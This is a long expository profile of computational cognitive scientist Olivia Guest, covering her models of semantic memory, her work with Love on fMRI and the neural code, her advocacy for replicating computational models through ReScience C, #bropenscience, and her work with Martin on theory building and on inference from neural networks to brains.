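# The career and work of Olivia Guest, computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University

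## Education and postdoctoral research, 2006 to 2020

Olivia Guest is a computational cognitive scientist from Cyprus. Since 2021 she has been an assistant professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands, where she studies how scientists build theories of the mind and what they can and cannot learn about the mind from artificial neural networks. She also writes critically about artificial intelligence (AI) and its use in universities.

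Guest moved to Britain in 2006 to study computer science at the University of York, and finished in 2009. An MSc in cognitive and decision sciences at University College London (UCL) followed in 2010, then a doctorate in psychological sciences at Birkbeck, University of London, which she completed in 2014 under Richard P. Cooper. She did postdoctoral work at the University of Oxford and then at UCL. The September 2016 preprint of *What the Success of Brain Imaging Implies about the Neural Code* (Guest and Love, 2016) lists her address as Oxford, and the version published in the journal *eLife* in January 2017 lists it as UCL. She then worked at RISE, an EU-funded research centre in Nicosia, Cyprus, and moved to the Netherlands in 2020.

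### Models, networks and semantic memory

A computational model is a theory of some mental capacity written as a program, which a researcher can run and compare with what people do. The program has to include every step, whereas a theory in ordinary prose can skip one without anyone noticing. In her doctoral thesis, *Re-evaluating Computational Models of Semantic Cognition*, Guest (2014) distinguishes the theory (the claims about the mind) from the model (a simplified working version of those claims) and the implementation (the code that runs). Code always contains details that no theory mentions, such as how large a correction the program makes after each mistake. Guest says the modeller should make such a detail part of the model or the theory if the results turn out to depend on it.

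Her models are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and passes it on through connections of varying strength, or weight. Training usually starts with small random weights. The program compares the network's output for an example with the correct output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Units between input and output, whose values nobody sets directly, are called hidden units. Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with such networks.

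Guest applied them to semantic memory, which is general knowledge about the world, such as what a horse is, rather than memory of events. Much of the evidence about it comes from people whose semantic memory is impaired. In semantic dementia, the temporal lobes of the brain waste away, and patients lose the meanings of words, objects and faces while their other abilities stay largely intact at first. One such patient drew a duck with four legs. Some survivors of herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, instead lose their knowledge of animals while keeping most of what they know about tools. Modellers therefore train a network until it performs like a healthy adult, damage it, and give it a version of the patients' tests.

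Guest first did this in her master's project, *Modelling Semantic Memory & Its Impairments Following Neural Damage* (2010). She trained a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off with some probability, and gradually damaged it to imitate patients. The network's scores followed broadly the same trend as the patients' scores, but she judged the model too narrow to capture semantic dementia in full.

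### Four accounts of semantic memory

By the time of Guest's doctorate, researchers had several accounts of how semantic memory works and why it fails. These accounts explained overlapping groups of patients but relied on partly incompatible assumptions. Guest rebuilt four of the accounts as computer programs to find out which assumptions mattered.

The oldest account, the modality-specific one, goes back to the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington and colleagues in the 1980s. It holds that the brain stores knowledge of what things look like separately from knowledge of what they are for. People know animals mainly by appearance and tools mainly by use, so damage to visual knowledge should mainly impair a patient's knowledge of animals. In 2000, Tyler and colleagues proposed the conceptual structure account, which has no separate stores. On this account, knowledge of a feature survives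 damage if the feature regularly occurs together with others. Eyes and seeing occur together in many animals, so knowledge of them survives, whereas stripes distinguish the zebra from other animals and are lost early.

Simmons and Barsalou's conceptual topography account, from 2003, describes layers of neurons that each detect patterns in the layer below, and it includes no knowledge separate from the senses. Guest knew of no earlier program that implemented it. The hub-and-spoke account of Tim Rogers and colleagues, from 2004, does include such knowledge. It places a hub near the front of the temporal lobes, which holds concepts in a form that belongs to no single sense, and "spokes" connect the hub to the areas for vision, hearing, language and so on.

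Tyler and colleagues' network is the simplest, with 24 input units, 20 hidden units and 24 output units, and it learns to copy 16 invented animals and artefacts from input to output. Guest reproduced it, then built a version whose hidden units also feed back into one another. She compared two copies of this version that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored perfectly, but one had arranged the 16 items internally as their features would suggest, while the other had grouped the categories in a way that the features did not predict. Two networks are a small sample, but they show that networks with perfect scores can organise their knowledge differently, and that organisation was what Tyler and colleagues wanted to explain.

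### The hub-and-spoke model

Most of the thesis concerns the hub. The model has 215 visible units in three pools: 40 for names, 64 for visual features such as being red, and 111 for verbal descriptions such as "can cut" or "makes a noise". Every visible unit connects in both directions to the hub, a set of 64 hidden units that also connect to one another. Each name switches on a single unit, so "robin" by itself carries no information about the bird.

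Suppose the network has learned its 48 objects and has to name a picture of a chicken. The experimenter sets the visual units to the chicken's features and holds them there. Activation flows into the hub, around it, out to the other units and back, step after step, until the values stop changing. The name unit with the highest activation is the answer. If no name unit passes 0.5, the experimenter records an omission, as for a patient who cannot find a word.

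The resting point is an attractor. Each concept is like the bottom of a valley, and a ball rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it starts in. Partial information, such as a bark or a picture, is enough to start the ball in the right valley.

To imitate brain damage, the experimenter sets a random share of the weights to zero. Rogers and colleagues argued that similar concepts have neighbouring valleys, which merge as the damage grows. The valleys for horse, pony, donkey and zebra merge into one for "horse", and later into one for "animal". Artefacts have less in common, so their valleys lie farther apart and mostly stay separate, though they become somewhat misshapen.

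Real patients sometimes decline like this. Guest reprints the answers of KL, a man with semantic dementia who named the same drawings in four rounds over about 18 months. For the elephant he said "elephant", then "horse" twice, and in the last round "animal". He called the chicken a "chicken" for two rounds, then a "bird", then an "animal". His answers for other drawings fit this pattern less well. He called the squirrel a cat, a chicken, a cat again and then a dog, and by the end he called the scissors "a machine".

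### What the rebuilding found

Guest built the hub model in three main versions. Two used backpropagation through time, a training method for networks with loops that treats each pass around the loop as another layer. The third was a Boltzmann machine, as in her master's project. In each test she repeated every level of damage 50 times, so that no result depended on one unlucky set of cuts.

Before damage, the two backpropagation networks behaved as Rogers and colleagues had reported, naming and sorting objects like healthy people, and their hidden units separated animals from artefacts. The Boltzmann machine scored perfectly at drawing and at matching words to pictures, but it never reached healthy scores in naming or sorting. Guest attributed this partly to the randomness of its units and thought that longer training might help, so the failure is only weak evidence against the theory.

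Rogers and colleagues had tested 15 patients on naming. Most of the patients' errors were omissions. Some were wrong names from the right category ("dog" for a horse), fewer were names that were too general, and almost none confused living with non-living things. The original network, when damaged, had reproduced this whole pattern. Guest's damaged networks produced too few omissions and often confused living with non-living things, even after fairly light damage. This confusion arose because the hidden-unit states for "cup" and "mouse" had ended up in the same cluster.

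The rebuilt networks had a similar problem with sorting. Their accuracy fell towards chance, whereas patients could still divide pictures into living things and objects when they had lost much else. In drawing, the networks reproduced the broad trend, making more errors as damage increased and more when drawing from memory than when copying after a delay. But patients tended to add false features to animals, such as four legs on a swan, while Guest's network added them more often to artefacts over most of the range of damage.

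She tried to close the gap by moving the 0.5 threshold, but this changed the mix of errors without improving the fit. The published description was incomplete and in places inconsistent. Two figures showed different numbers of units, and a 2007 paper on the same model reported 10,000 rounds of training where the original had 400. Rogers sent her the original training patterns and some missing settings, and she trained further networks with them, but the errors between living and non-living things remained.

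Guest considered the possibility of a mistake in her own code and thought it unlikely, since her undamaged networks had learned as the original did. That argument is better at excluding a gross blunder than a subtle one. The other explanations she offered were an unreported detail of the original training and luck in the starting weights or the order of examples. Either would be awkward for the theory. If neighbouring valleys merge tidily only under special conditions, then attractors alone do not explain why a patient calls a zebra an animal, and the theory needs a further rule about how attractors behave after damage. (Guest and Cooper took up the general problem of underspecified models in a paper the same year.)

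Guest built the remaining two models, modality-specific and conceptual topography, from self-organising maps, which are grids of cells that place similar items close together. She trained them on patterns designed like the hub model's. Their architecture and learning rules had little in common with those of the hub networks, yet they broke down in much the same way when damaged. Since all these networks shared the training patterns, Guest concluded that the statistics of the patterns organised the networks, whatever their architecture. She warned against attributing a result to a hub before testing alternatives.

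A related question was whether the kind of damage done to a model affects its results. In 2007 Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used the hub model to explain why semantic dementia and herpes encephalitis look different, removing connections to imitate the first and adding random noise to the weights to imitate the second. In Guest's modality-specific model, the form of damage made no qualitative difference. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (2020), Guest, Caso and Cooper presented case studies of two influential models and found that the form of damage can change the results, but that whether it does depends on fairly subtle properties of the training examples. Modellers therefore need to do a good deal of checking before they link one form of damage to one disease.

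### The patients behind the models

In the last chapter of her thesis, Guest checked each of the four rules in Rogers and colleagues' summary of semantic dementia against the wider clinical literature. According to these rules, patients keep general knowledge longer than specific knowledge, wrongly extend typical properties to related objects, do better with pictures than with words, and make different errors with living and non-living things.

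The first was reasonably well supported, although healthy people show a milder form of the same pattern. Rogers and colleagues had reported no significance test for pictures and words, and it was unclear whether the two were equally complex. The rule about living and non-living things had the weakest support, partly because of evidence from the theory's own proponents. Lambon Ralph and colleagues wrote in 2007 that among 30 patients tested with proper controls, only one was worse with living things.

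Guest thought that stretching typical properties over related objects described the middle of the illness better than the beginning or the end. Her counterexample was a patient known as JL, who called a pumpkin, a fish and a peacock "vehicle", and a telephone and a piano "animal". Guest's networks made these same errors, which the original network avoided. If JL is typical, her networks look less wrong and the original's success less impressive. But JL made most of these errors in the later rounds of testing, and an earlier report on five classic patients contains none, so the case leaves the question largely open.

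Guest concluded that modellers must first list the symptoms a network has to show, based on enough patients. A doctor who suspects semantic dementia can look at a brain scan as well as test scores, but a modeller has only the network's output. Enough patients are hard to find, since the disease affects an estimated one to five people per 100,000 aged 45 to 64. Despite her criticism, Guest called the hub-and-spoke account the most complete and convincing of the four, and she expected that something like a hub exists in the brain.

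### Labels, brain scans and the neural code

At Oxford, Guest moved from studying how concepts are lost to studying how they are acquired. She describes a project on how infants use labels to form categories on her page as a fellow of the Software Sustainability Institute. A child who hears "dog" might treat the word as one more feature of the animal, like fur or barking, or the word might come to control how the child sorts animals. Guest wanted to know whether labels change from the first role to the second. She held that only models could answer this, because the question is which learning mechanisms could produce infants' behaviour from the information they take in.

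She then worked with Bradley C. Love on brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve activity. The signal trails the activity by about two seconds and peaks after five or six, while neurons work in milliseconds. A single voxel, the smallest cube in the image, contains roughly a million neurons. Researchers can still infer from such scans what category of word a person is reading. Guest and Love (2017) asked what the neural code, the way brain activity represents things, must be like for such coarse measurements to reveal this.

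Part of the answer is that a voxel adds up the activity within it, so different patterns can give the same total, just as 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 both come to 8. If neurons that respond alike sit together, the totals differ from voxel to voxel and the scan picks up a pattern, but if they are thoroughly mixed, every voxel gives the same total. fMRI would also miss a code that relied on how bursty the firing was while the average rate stayed constant. The success of fMRI shows that the brain cannot rely only on codes that use precise timing, but it does not rule them out.

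The other requirement is what Guest and Love call functional smoothness: similar stimuli must produce similar activity. Write *f* for the process that turns a stimulus *x* into a pattern of activity *y*. Then *f* is functionally smooth if

sim(x₁, x₂) ∝ sim(y₁, y₂),

where sim is a measure of similarity such as correlation. Many imaging studies depend on this. They check, for instance, whether a robin and a sparrow evoke more similar activity than a robin and a penguin do.

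Guest and Love ruled out factorial codes by proof. If stimuli have three features, A, B and C, each either −1 or +1, a factorial code represents each stimulus by eight numbers: a constant 1, the three features, and their products AB, AC, BC and ABC. Changing only C flips the sign of the four numbers that involve C and leaves the other four unchanged, so multiplying the old and new patterns entry by entry and adding the results gives 4 − 4 = 0. The sum is also zero for any other two different stimuli. In matrix terms, the eight patterns divided by √8 form an orthogonal matrix Q, so QQᵀ = I. Every pair of stimuli is therefore equally dissimilar, and a scan of a region that used only this code could never show that robins resemble sparrows.

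Hash coding fails for a similar reason. Engineers design cryptographic hash functions to give even nearly identical inputs unrelated, arbitrary-looking outputs. Guest and Love illustrated this with SHA-1, a standard example.

Neural networks did better in simulation. Guest and Love made a prototype from 100 random numbers, created 19 distorted versions of it with increasing noise, and fed them all to 100 networks with random weights and up to eight layers. Even without training, the networks' internal patterns became less like their pattern for the prototype as the distortion grew, so a simulated scanner could recover the similarities, though each added layer made this harder.

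They also examined a deep network, one with many layers, that had learned to classify photographs of mopeds, tigers, guitars and other things. Its earlier layers were functionally smooth. Smoothness broke down in the later ones, and the most advanced layers behaved almost like a hash function. A plausible reason is that the network has to give a robin and a sparrow separate labels however alike they look. Some researchers use deep networks as models of the ventral stream, the brain's route from early vision to object recognition. If the comparison holds, scans should have more trouble recovering similarities towards the end of that route. However, the argument constrains the code only in regions where fMRI has succeeded. A region where scans find nothing might be using a hash-like code, or the scanner might be missing what is there.

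### Redistricting and fairness

Guest and Love also worked with Frank Kanayet on electoral redistricting. *Gerrymandering and Computational Redistricting* (2019) describes an algorithm that draws districts by keeping the voters in each one as close together as possible. Using US census data, they found that computed and actual districts differed most in compactness in large states. They had predicted this, reasoning that big maps overtax human planners.

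In Cyprus, Guest worked with Styliani Kleanthous, Jahna Otterbacher and others on the fairness of algorithms. For *To "See" is to Stereotype*, they pasted pictures of people onto backgrounds that carry gender stereotypes and ran the resulting images through five commercial image-tagging services. Adding a background made three of the services worse at inferring the person's gender. Two services registered both background and gender, and the more accurate of them produced output that looked more like human stereotyping.

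## Replication, ReScience C and open science

Others besides Guest also found published models hard to rebuild. While she was working on her doctorate, Addyman and French (2012), in *Computational Modeling in Cognitive Science*, complained that modellers rarely released their code, and that anyone who tried to program a model from the article alone got stuck on missing details. Most psychologists therefore read about models and never ran one. Addyman and French told their colleagues, "Your code is your model." They wanted every modelling paper to come with a working version that needed no programming skill, preferably on a web page, and wanted journal editors to require one. Casual users would watch the published simulation, more motivated ones would change its settings or try their own data, and other modellers would alter the code.

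Cooper and Guest (2014) agreed in *Implementations are not specifications* that models should be as freely available as data, but warned against mistaking the code for the model. A specification states what a program must do to count as a model of a given theory, while the implementation, as in Guest's thesis, is the code that runs.

For example, a theory might be that people confuse similar faces because memory is noisy, and an article might describe a model that stores each face as a list of numbers and adds random noise at recall. A programmer implementing the model has to choose a programming language and a formula for the noise, perhaps the bell curve (Gaussian). In lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, the language counts as an insignificant choice and Gaussian noise as a changeable one. Anyone who reruns the original program uses the same Gaussian noise and so gets the original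 result. A second programmer who has only the article might spread the noise evenly over a range instead. If both programs confuse the same faces, the shape of the noise probably doesn't matter. If only the first does, its success depended on an unstated assumption, which the authors must add to the specification.

Rewriting a model's code may not reveal such an assumption if both programmers make the same choice. Cooper and Guest therefore recommended that modellers experiment with the code as well as rewrite it, to find out which details affect the result.

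Guest also argued for rebuilding models as a fellow of the Software Sustainability Institute, a British organisation that promotes better research software. On her fellowship profile, she writes that modellers need to rebuild a model before they can investigate or extend it, because often neither the code nor an unambiguous specification is available. She warns that cognitive modelling could face its own replication crisis if modellers ignore the problem.

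### The 2016 exchange

In autumn 2016 Guest took the argument to other disciplines with Nicolas Rougier, a computational neuroscientist at the French research institute Inria. They opened a discussion, *Computational Modelling Across Disciplines* (2016), in the CDS Newsletter, which goes to researchers who study learning and development in people and robots. They wrote that a second team should be able to recreate a model from its specification, ideally without asking the authors for advice or looking at their code. If the team cannot, the model has failed an important test, even if the original program runs perfectly.

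In 2016 Guest and Rougier called rerunning the original code "replication" and rewriting it "reproduction". ReScience C, the journal that Guest now helps to edit, reverses the terms, using "reproduction" for rerunning the original code and "replication" for writing new code from the published description.

French and Addyman replied that the focus on specifications was misplaced. They pointed out that a model's description may be scattered over half a dozen papers, and asked who would check that it was complete. Guest had met this problem with the hub-and-spoke model. French and Addyman also supported their case for usable code with an example. Addyman had put a web version of TRACX, their model of how people pick out words in a stream of syllables, online, and a graduate student who tried it could not get the published results. French found that the model was fine but that he had made a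 mistake in the spreadsheet he used to calculate the averages. Correcting it improved the fit of the next version of the model. This is good evidence for sharing code, since the student would probably not have built the model herself just to check an average. But the mistake was in the arithmetic after the simulation, so it has little bearing on whether the code contained hidden assumptions.

Konrad Hinsen, a biophysicist, argued that rewriting software inspires trust when it works but is not always practical, because complex software can take many years to write and a journal article cannot describe a very complex model adequately. The psychologist Celeste Kidd wanted to go further than rewriting. She argued that if a theory holds that people maximise some reward, then two programs that maximise it by different methods should both behave like people. If only one does, the theory is really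 about that method.

Gureckis and Rich, in *Computationally Reproducible Experiments*, replied that models are only as good as the data they are meant to explain, and that many psychology findings had failed to replicate in other laboratories. They recommended running experiments in a web browser, where a program controls every step from consent to debriefing, so that another laboratory can repeat the procedure exactly. Guest and Rougier answered that checking an experiment and checking a model are separate tasks, though they accepted that a model has a problem if the phenomenon does not occur as described. Guest's thesis supports Gureckis and Rich's point about data, since careful programming cannot make up for weak evidence about the patients' symptoms.

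### Is sharing all the code enough?

Miłkowski, Hensel and Hohol (2018), in *Replicability or reproducibility?*, use the two words as Guest and Rougier did in 2016. They trace the confusion over the terms to an influential 2009 paper by Drummond, after which many authors swapped the older meanings. They think an article should contain everything a reader needs to rebuild the model and nothing else, with the code and data in a public repository. Submitting more material can hinder review. When reviewers for *The Journal of Neuroscience* began asking for code, authors sent too much for them to judge its quality, and in 2010 the journal stopped accepting supplementary material.

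Their main example is an attempt by Manninen and colleagues to rebuild four models of astrocytes, a type of brain cell, from the published equations. They succeeded with only one. The articles on the other three left out necessary information, and two of those articles contained serious mathematical mistakes.

Miłkowski and his co-authors agree with Cooper and Guest that a good specification is needed, but they call it a minor obstacle to progress when nobody can rerun the original. Guest's later colleagues at ReScience take the problem more seriously. *Sustainable computational science* (Rougier, Hinsen et al., 2017), a paper with 45 authors including Guest, points out that when a rewrite fails and the original code is missing, it can be very hard to discover why. Guest's work on the hub-and-spoke model ended in much this position.

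A later experiment suggests how much information a written description leaves out. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to recompute the results of a study on immigration and policy preferences. Among teams given the original code, 95.7% of results matched the original in direction and statistical significance, compared with 89.3% among teams given only a description of the method and results. A statistical analysis like this one usually leaves fewer decisions open than a model of the mind, so the gap may well be wider for cognitive models.

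### How ReScience C works

Rougier and a colleague, Topalidou, needed a recently published brain model for their work with neurobiologists. Its author had left the laboratory, the article was incomplete and partly inaccurate, and the 6,000 lines of original code would not compile. They spent three months replicating the model in 250 lines of Python, then had nowhere to publish the result. This gave Rougier a reason to found ReScience, now ReScience C, with Hinsen in September 2015 to publish such replications.

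Authors submitting to ReScience C may replicate a published computational study from any science if an editor has the expertise to handle it. They may not replicate their own work or that of close collaborators, because people tend to carry their biases into a second version. They write new code from the original article alone, unless they document an exception. They submit this code with a short article that identifies the original study, explains the code, describes any difficulties and gives their reasons for thinking the replication succeeded or failed. The code must be open source and not depend on commercial software such as MATLAB, because the price would keep some readers from running it.

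Review takes place on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. An editor first checks the submission and, unless they reject it, assigns two reviewers. The reviewers download and run the code, then discuss any problems with the authors in a public thread that anyone can read and anyone with an account can join. Novelty and importance do not affect the decision, since the work is by definition not new.

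The editors accept a successful replication when both reviewers can run the code, obtain the results in the accompanying article, and consider them close enough to those of the original study. No general numerical threshold defines "close enough" because it depends on the kind of computation, so Rougier and colleagues leave the judgement to experts in the field.

When a replication fails, the editors also contact the original authors and invite the community to look for mistakes in the new code. If nobody finds any, the editors publish the article and declare the original result non-replicable. Titles begin with "Re" for a replication or "Rp" for a reproduction, with a negation sign in front if the attempt failed.

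The journal is free for authors and readers. Editors and reviewers are volunteers, GitHub provides free hosting, and Zenodo, an archive funded by research organisations, keeps permanent copies in case GitHub changes its terms. Rougier and colleagues saw the lack of a budget as an advantage, because nobody could influence the journal by threatening to cut its funding.

In its first two years the journal published 17 articles, most of them in computational neuroscience. Review took about 100 days on average and involved about 50 comments. All 17 replications were successful, which Rougier and colleagues regarded as a bias. Researchers were reluctant to publish failures even when they could prove the original wrong, and young researchers risked their careers by contradicting someone senior. The journal's early record therefore cannot show how often published models fail. Guest's attempt to rebuild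 the hub-and-spoke model, which partly failed, is the kind of result missing from that record.

Some of the published replications were also hard to rerun. Authors and reviewers from the same field often had the same software libraries installed, so neither noticed that the code depended on them. Rougier and colleagues expected most of the code to stop working eventually anyway. They thought the long-term value of a replication lay in the accompanying article, which together with the original should let a competent scientist rebuild the model 20 years later. Guest had taken a similar position with Cooper.

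### The journal in 2026

The journal has grown slowly. In May 2019, four years after the launch, ReScience (2019) had published around 25 articles and had roughly 100 editors and reviewers. The journal's site now lists Guest and Rougier as editors-in-chief. It gives no date for her appointment, but she was taking part in editorial planning by 2023, when the editors began preparing a move to Open Journals, the platform behind *The Journal of Open Source Software*. They tested the new system on an editorial of their own, and Guest, one of its authors, agreed in the public thread on ReScience C to act as its editor as well.

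The French open science programme Ouvrir la science gave Inria €14,256 for the move, although the journal usually runs without funding. The programme lists the project as completed, with the design of the new website as the main result. In January 2026, however, the move was still unfinished. The new site showed no published papers, and the journal was still using the old one. The first article of volume 11 appeared there that month. *[Re] Curve-Fitting with Piecewise Parametric Cubics* (Perazzo, Castro and colleagues, 2026) replicated a curve-fitting method.

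### "#bropenscience"

Replication and shared code are part of the wider open science movement, which Guest supports and has also criticised. In June 2017, after a discussion with other women in the movement about aggressive behaviour online, she coined the hashtag #bropenscience on Twitter. She and Kirstie Whitaker, a brain-imaging researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, explained the term in *#bropenscience is broken science* (Whitaker and Guest, 2020), published in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. They define a "bro" by behaviour and say that not all bros are men. A bro is condescending, prescribes rules that sound sensible but are hard for others to follow, and has trouble accepting that other people work under different conditions.

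Whitaker's own research is done under such conditions. She often cannot share her data because the participants have not consented to public use and mental health records are easy to misuse. Researchers from poorer countries may be unable to get a visa or afford the trip to a conference, and hard of hearing colleagues lose track when a speaker doesn't use a microphone. Whitaker and Guest also blame informal leadership for exclusion. When a group has no written rules for making decisions, only insiders know how it makes them, and they tend to promote people like themselves.

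They recommend codes of conduct, live transcription, money for childcare and changes to hiring, and they expect the most from editors and tenured academics. For individual researchers, they cite the psychologist Christina Bergmann, who compared open science to a buffet where people take what is useful now and come back for more later.

The article is an opinion piece. Whitaker and Guest cite research by Murphy and colleagues for the claim that open science is even less diverse than psychology as a whole. Their account of how bros behave comes mainly from experience, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. Others have reported similar experiences. A post on a University of Sussex blog, *It's 2021… and we are still dealing with misogyny* (2021), describes how a crowd of critics attacked a paper online in the name of open science. One of the critics later read the paper carefully and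 gave the authors constructive feedback.

The term has caught on to some extent. FORRT, a community that promotes training in open research, included it in a glossary of more than 250 terms, which has 112 authors according to the University of Jena. The entry refers readers to *Navigating Open Science as Early Career Feminist Researchers* (Pownall, Talbot and colleagues, 2021), which notes that some early-career researchers have championed the movement and proposed new tools for it.

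Whitaker and Guest hold that science is open only if it is open to everyone. A blogger at Fossils and Shit, by contrast, expects open science and replicable science to develop like the free software and open source movements, which cooperate on practical projects but have different goals. The blogger expects the two to work separately where a project needs a commitment to justice.

Guest also doubts that the standard reforms suit every kind of research. She wrote in 2020 that problems of replicability and openness take very different forms in her own field or do not arise there at all. She wanted modellers to open up their theories as well as their code, and in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, she and Martin called for "open theory".

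## Radboud University and the work on theory with Andrea E. Martin

Guest wrote the paper on open theory while she was in Nicosia. Her co-author, Andrea E. Martin, studies how the brain processes language and leads a group on language and computation in neural systems at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and the Donders Institute, both in Nijmegen. Guest moved to Nijmegen in 2020 to work with Martin. The following year she became an assistant professor at Radboud University, in the Donders Centre for Cognition and the School of Artificial Intelligence. By May 2026 the university listed her as an associate professor.

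Her course AI as a Science ran from 2020/21 to 2024/25, and its manual has been public since July 2025. She won the university's Talent Award in 2024, and she thinks this was partly because she tries to find out why some students feel excluded. In an interview for the university, *The Educational Passion of Olivia Guest*, she says she lets students explore almost any topic and question anything, including what counts as an academic reference. She also says she once left academia because it was so difficult for junior people, especially women.

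### From framework to data

Guest and Martin describe psychological research as a path through six levels: framework, theory, specification, implementation, hypothesis and data. A framework is a general way of thinking about the mind. A theory proposes causes for a set of phenomena, and a hypothesis is a statement narrow enough to test with statistics.

Guest's doctoral work illustrates all six. The framework was connectionism, and one of the theories was the hub-and-spoke account. The specification described the pools of units and their connections, and the implementation was her code. One hypothesis was that damage would leave the division between animals and objects largely intact, and the data were the patients' answers.

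Guest and Martin borrow the term "path function" from thermodynamics, where it means a quantity that depends on the route as well as the end points. For example, two cities may be 100 km apart by road and 150 km apart by rail. They argue that what a result explains similarly depends on how the researchers arrived at it. Many psychologists go straight from a framework or a hunch to a hypothesis and leave the three levels in between unstated. If the result is significant, nobody can tell exactly which theory it supports.

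Researchers may move up the path at any time, but after a surprise they may not continue down until they have resolved it at a higher level. If the data contradict the hypothesis, they can reject the hypothesis, but they cannot reject the theory with the same confidence, because the fault may lie in the specification or the code. They must not invent a new hypothesis to fit the data and leave everything above it unchanged, a practice psychologists call HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known).

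Guest and Martin argue that it is legitimate to change a theory after seeing the data. Their example is the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied bullet holes in warplanes that had returned from combat. Wald realised that the sample contained only survivors, so the holes marked places where a plane could be hit and still get home.

Surprises at higher levels need different fixes. If a program does something the theory ought to forbid, the theory may be too loose, in which case the modeller has to tighten it and then change the specification and code to match. If the program does something nobody has observed in people, the theory may again be too loose, or the modeller may have found a prediction to test. If a detail of the code turns out to determine the result, the modeller adds it to the specification, as Cooper and Guest had recommended. A theory that nobody can turn into a coherent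 specification has to be revised or, in rare cases, abandoned. Frameworks are the hardest to test, because data bear on them only after someone has derived a particular theory and model.

Reforms such as preregistration, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis in advance, apply to the bottom two levels. Even at those levels, researchers have many choices. Guest was among the nearly 200 researchers who wrote *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), for which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams used identical methods of analysis, and their conclusions varied considerably.

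Guest and Martin predict more replication crises if psychology continues to avoid modelling. They say that most failed replications have been in areas with little formal modelling, but they give no figures. Those areas also differ from the others in many ways besides their use of models.

### The pizza problem

The paper's worked example began with a post on Twitter. A pizzeria offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza, and the customer wants as much food as possible. Guest and Martin treat each pizza as a circle, so the amount of food in an order is

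φ = NπR²,

where N is the number of pizzas and R is the radius. The customer should choose the order with the larger φ. Two 12-inch pizzas come to 2 × π × 6² = 72π, or about 226 square inches. One 18-inch pizza comes to π × 9² = 81π, or about 254 square inches, which is an eighth more.

Many Twitter users were surprised, although everyone learns the formula at school. Guest and Martin suggest that these people compared the number of pizzas while believing they were comparing the amount of food. They call this a "pizza problem", in which people agree on the concepts but run different models in their heads.

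While turning the formula into a short Python program, Guest and Martin noticed that they could add up the areas of the pizzas one at a time. The program could also then handle orders of different sizes, such as one 11-inch and one 13-inch pizza, which total about 228 square inches. They changed the specification to match but kept the verbal theory that the customer wants the most food.

Arithmetic is enough to correct the intuition, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that the model can be run on paper. A computer becomes necessary when a model is too large to work through by hand, as the hub networks were. The example is also easy because nobody disputes how to calculate the area of a circle. Psychologists more often disagree about what belongs in the formula. A customer who likes crust, for instance, should take the two small pizzas, which have about 75 inches of edge against 57 for the large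 one. Guest and Martin see this as a strength of modelling, since anyone who prefers crust can change the formula and see what follows. But the formula can't be used to decide what the customer should want, and a precise model can still be a model of the wrong thing. *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, which cites their paper, takes the opposing side in its title.

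### From neural networks to brains

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Guest and Martin looked for a similar mismatch in cognitive computational neuroscience. Researchers in this field often show the same pictures to a person in a scanner and to a deep network. They work out which pictures produce similar activity in each, then correlate the two sets of similarities. Some draw strong conclusions from a high correlation. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte wrote in 2014 that their network-based representation "fully explains" their data from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects.

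Let Q stand for "the model works as the brain does" and P for "the model's output matches brain data". The argument that worries Guest and Martin is:

1. If Q, then P.
2. P.
3. Therefore Q.

Logicians call this affirming the consequent. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because something other than Q may have produced the match.

Researchers seldom set the argument out like this, and it often looks like a valid argument from the premise "if P, then Q", meaning that if a network matches human data, it works like the brain. Guest and Martin show that the field doesn't believe this premise. If it were true, a network that did not work like the brain could not match human data. Adversarial images test this. By changing a photograph in ways that people cannot see, researchers can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Nobody concludes that the network's earlier match with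 human data was not a match after all. Researchers usually say that the network needs different training or a different design. So they accept "if P, then Q" when the model succeeds and ignore it when the model fails. The premise they can defend is "if Q, then P", meaning that a network that works like the brain will match human data, but this does not let them infer a mechanism from a match.

The underlying difficulty is multiple realisability, the principle that very different mechanisms can do the same job. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two clocks that look alike and tell the same time, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Someone who had seen inside only the clockwork one might conclude that the other also needs winding. We can open a clock to check, but the brain's mechanisms are what the field is trying to discover.

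Guest and Martin, following the philosopher John Norton, say that an inference from one case to another is sound only if facts about the subject justify it. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of an element can generalise to other samples because the element is the same substance throughout, but can't do the same with wax, which can be a mixture of different substances. Guest and Martin think the necessary facts are still missing for networks and brains.

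### The modellers' reply

Researchers who use networks as models of the brain can reply that they never claimed a deductive proof. Scientists usually infer the best available explanation from accumulated evidence, and a network that predicts brain activity in many regions and tasks is a better candidate than one that predicts it in a few.

Guest and Martin's own examples partly support this reply. They quote a sentence from Rogers and colleagues' paper on the hub model that says the match with human performance "suggests" that the model "may provide a good analog" to the human system. They use the sentence first as an example of a strong claim and later as an example of more careful wording. They do not count how often researchers commit the fallacy, and say only that the literature does not rule it out.

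Guest and Martin also concede that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and they recommend using it. But they argue that it requires a selection of good explanations, and that the field may not have any yet. They ask modellers to name the property of a network that is supposed to explain the brain. Saying that both turn inputs into outputs nonlinearly would not be enough, since this is true of everything the brain does.

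Bayes' rule gives a way to judge how much a match is worth:

odds of Q after the match = odds of Q before × P(match | Q) / P(match | not Q).

Suppose a network has a 10% chance of working as the brain does, and that any network that does would match the data. If half of all networks with other mechanisms would also match, a match raises the probability to about 18%. If only one in a hundred of them would, a match raises it to about 92%.

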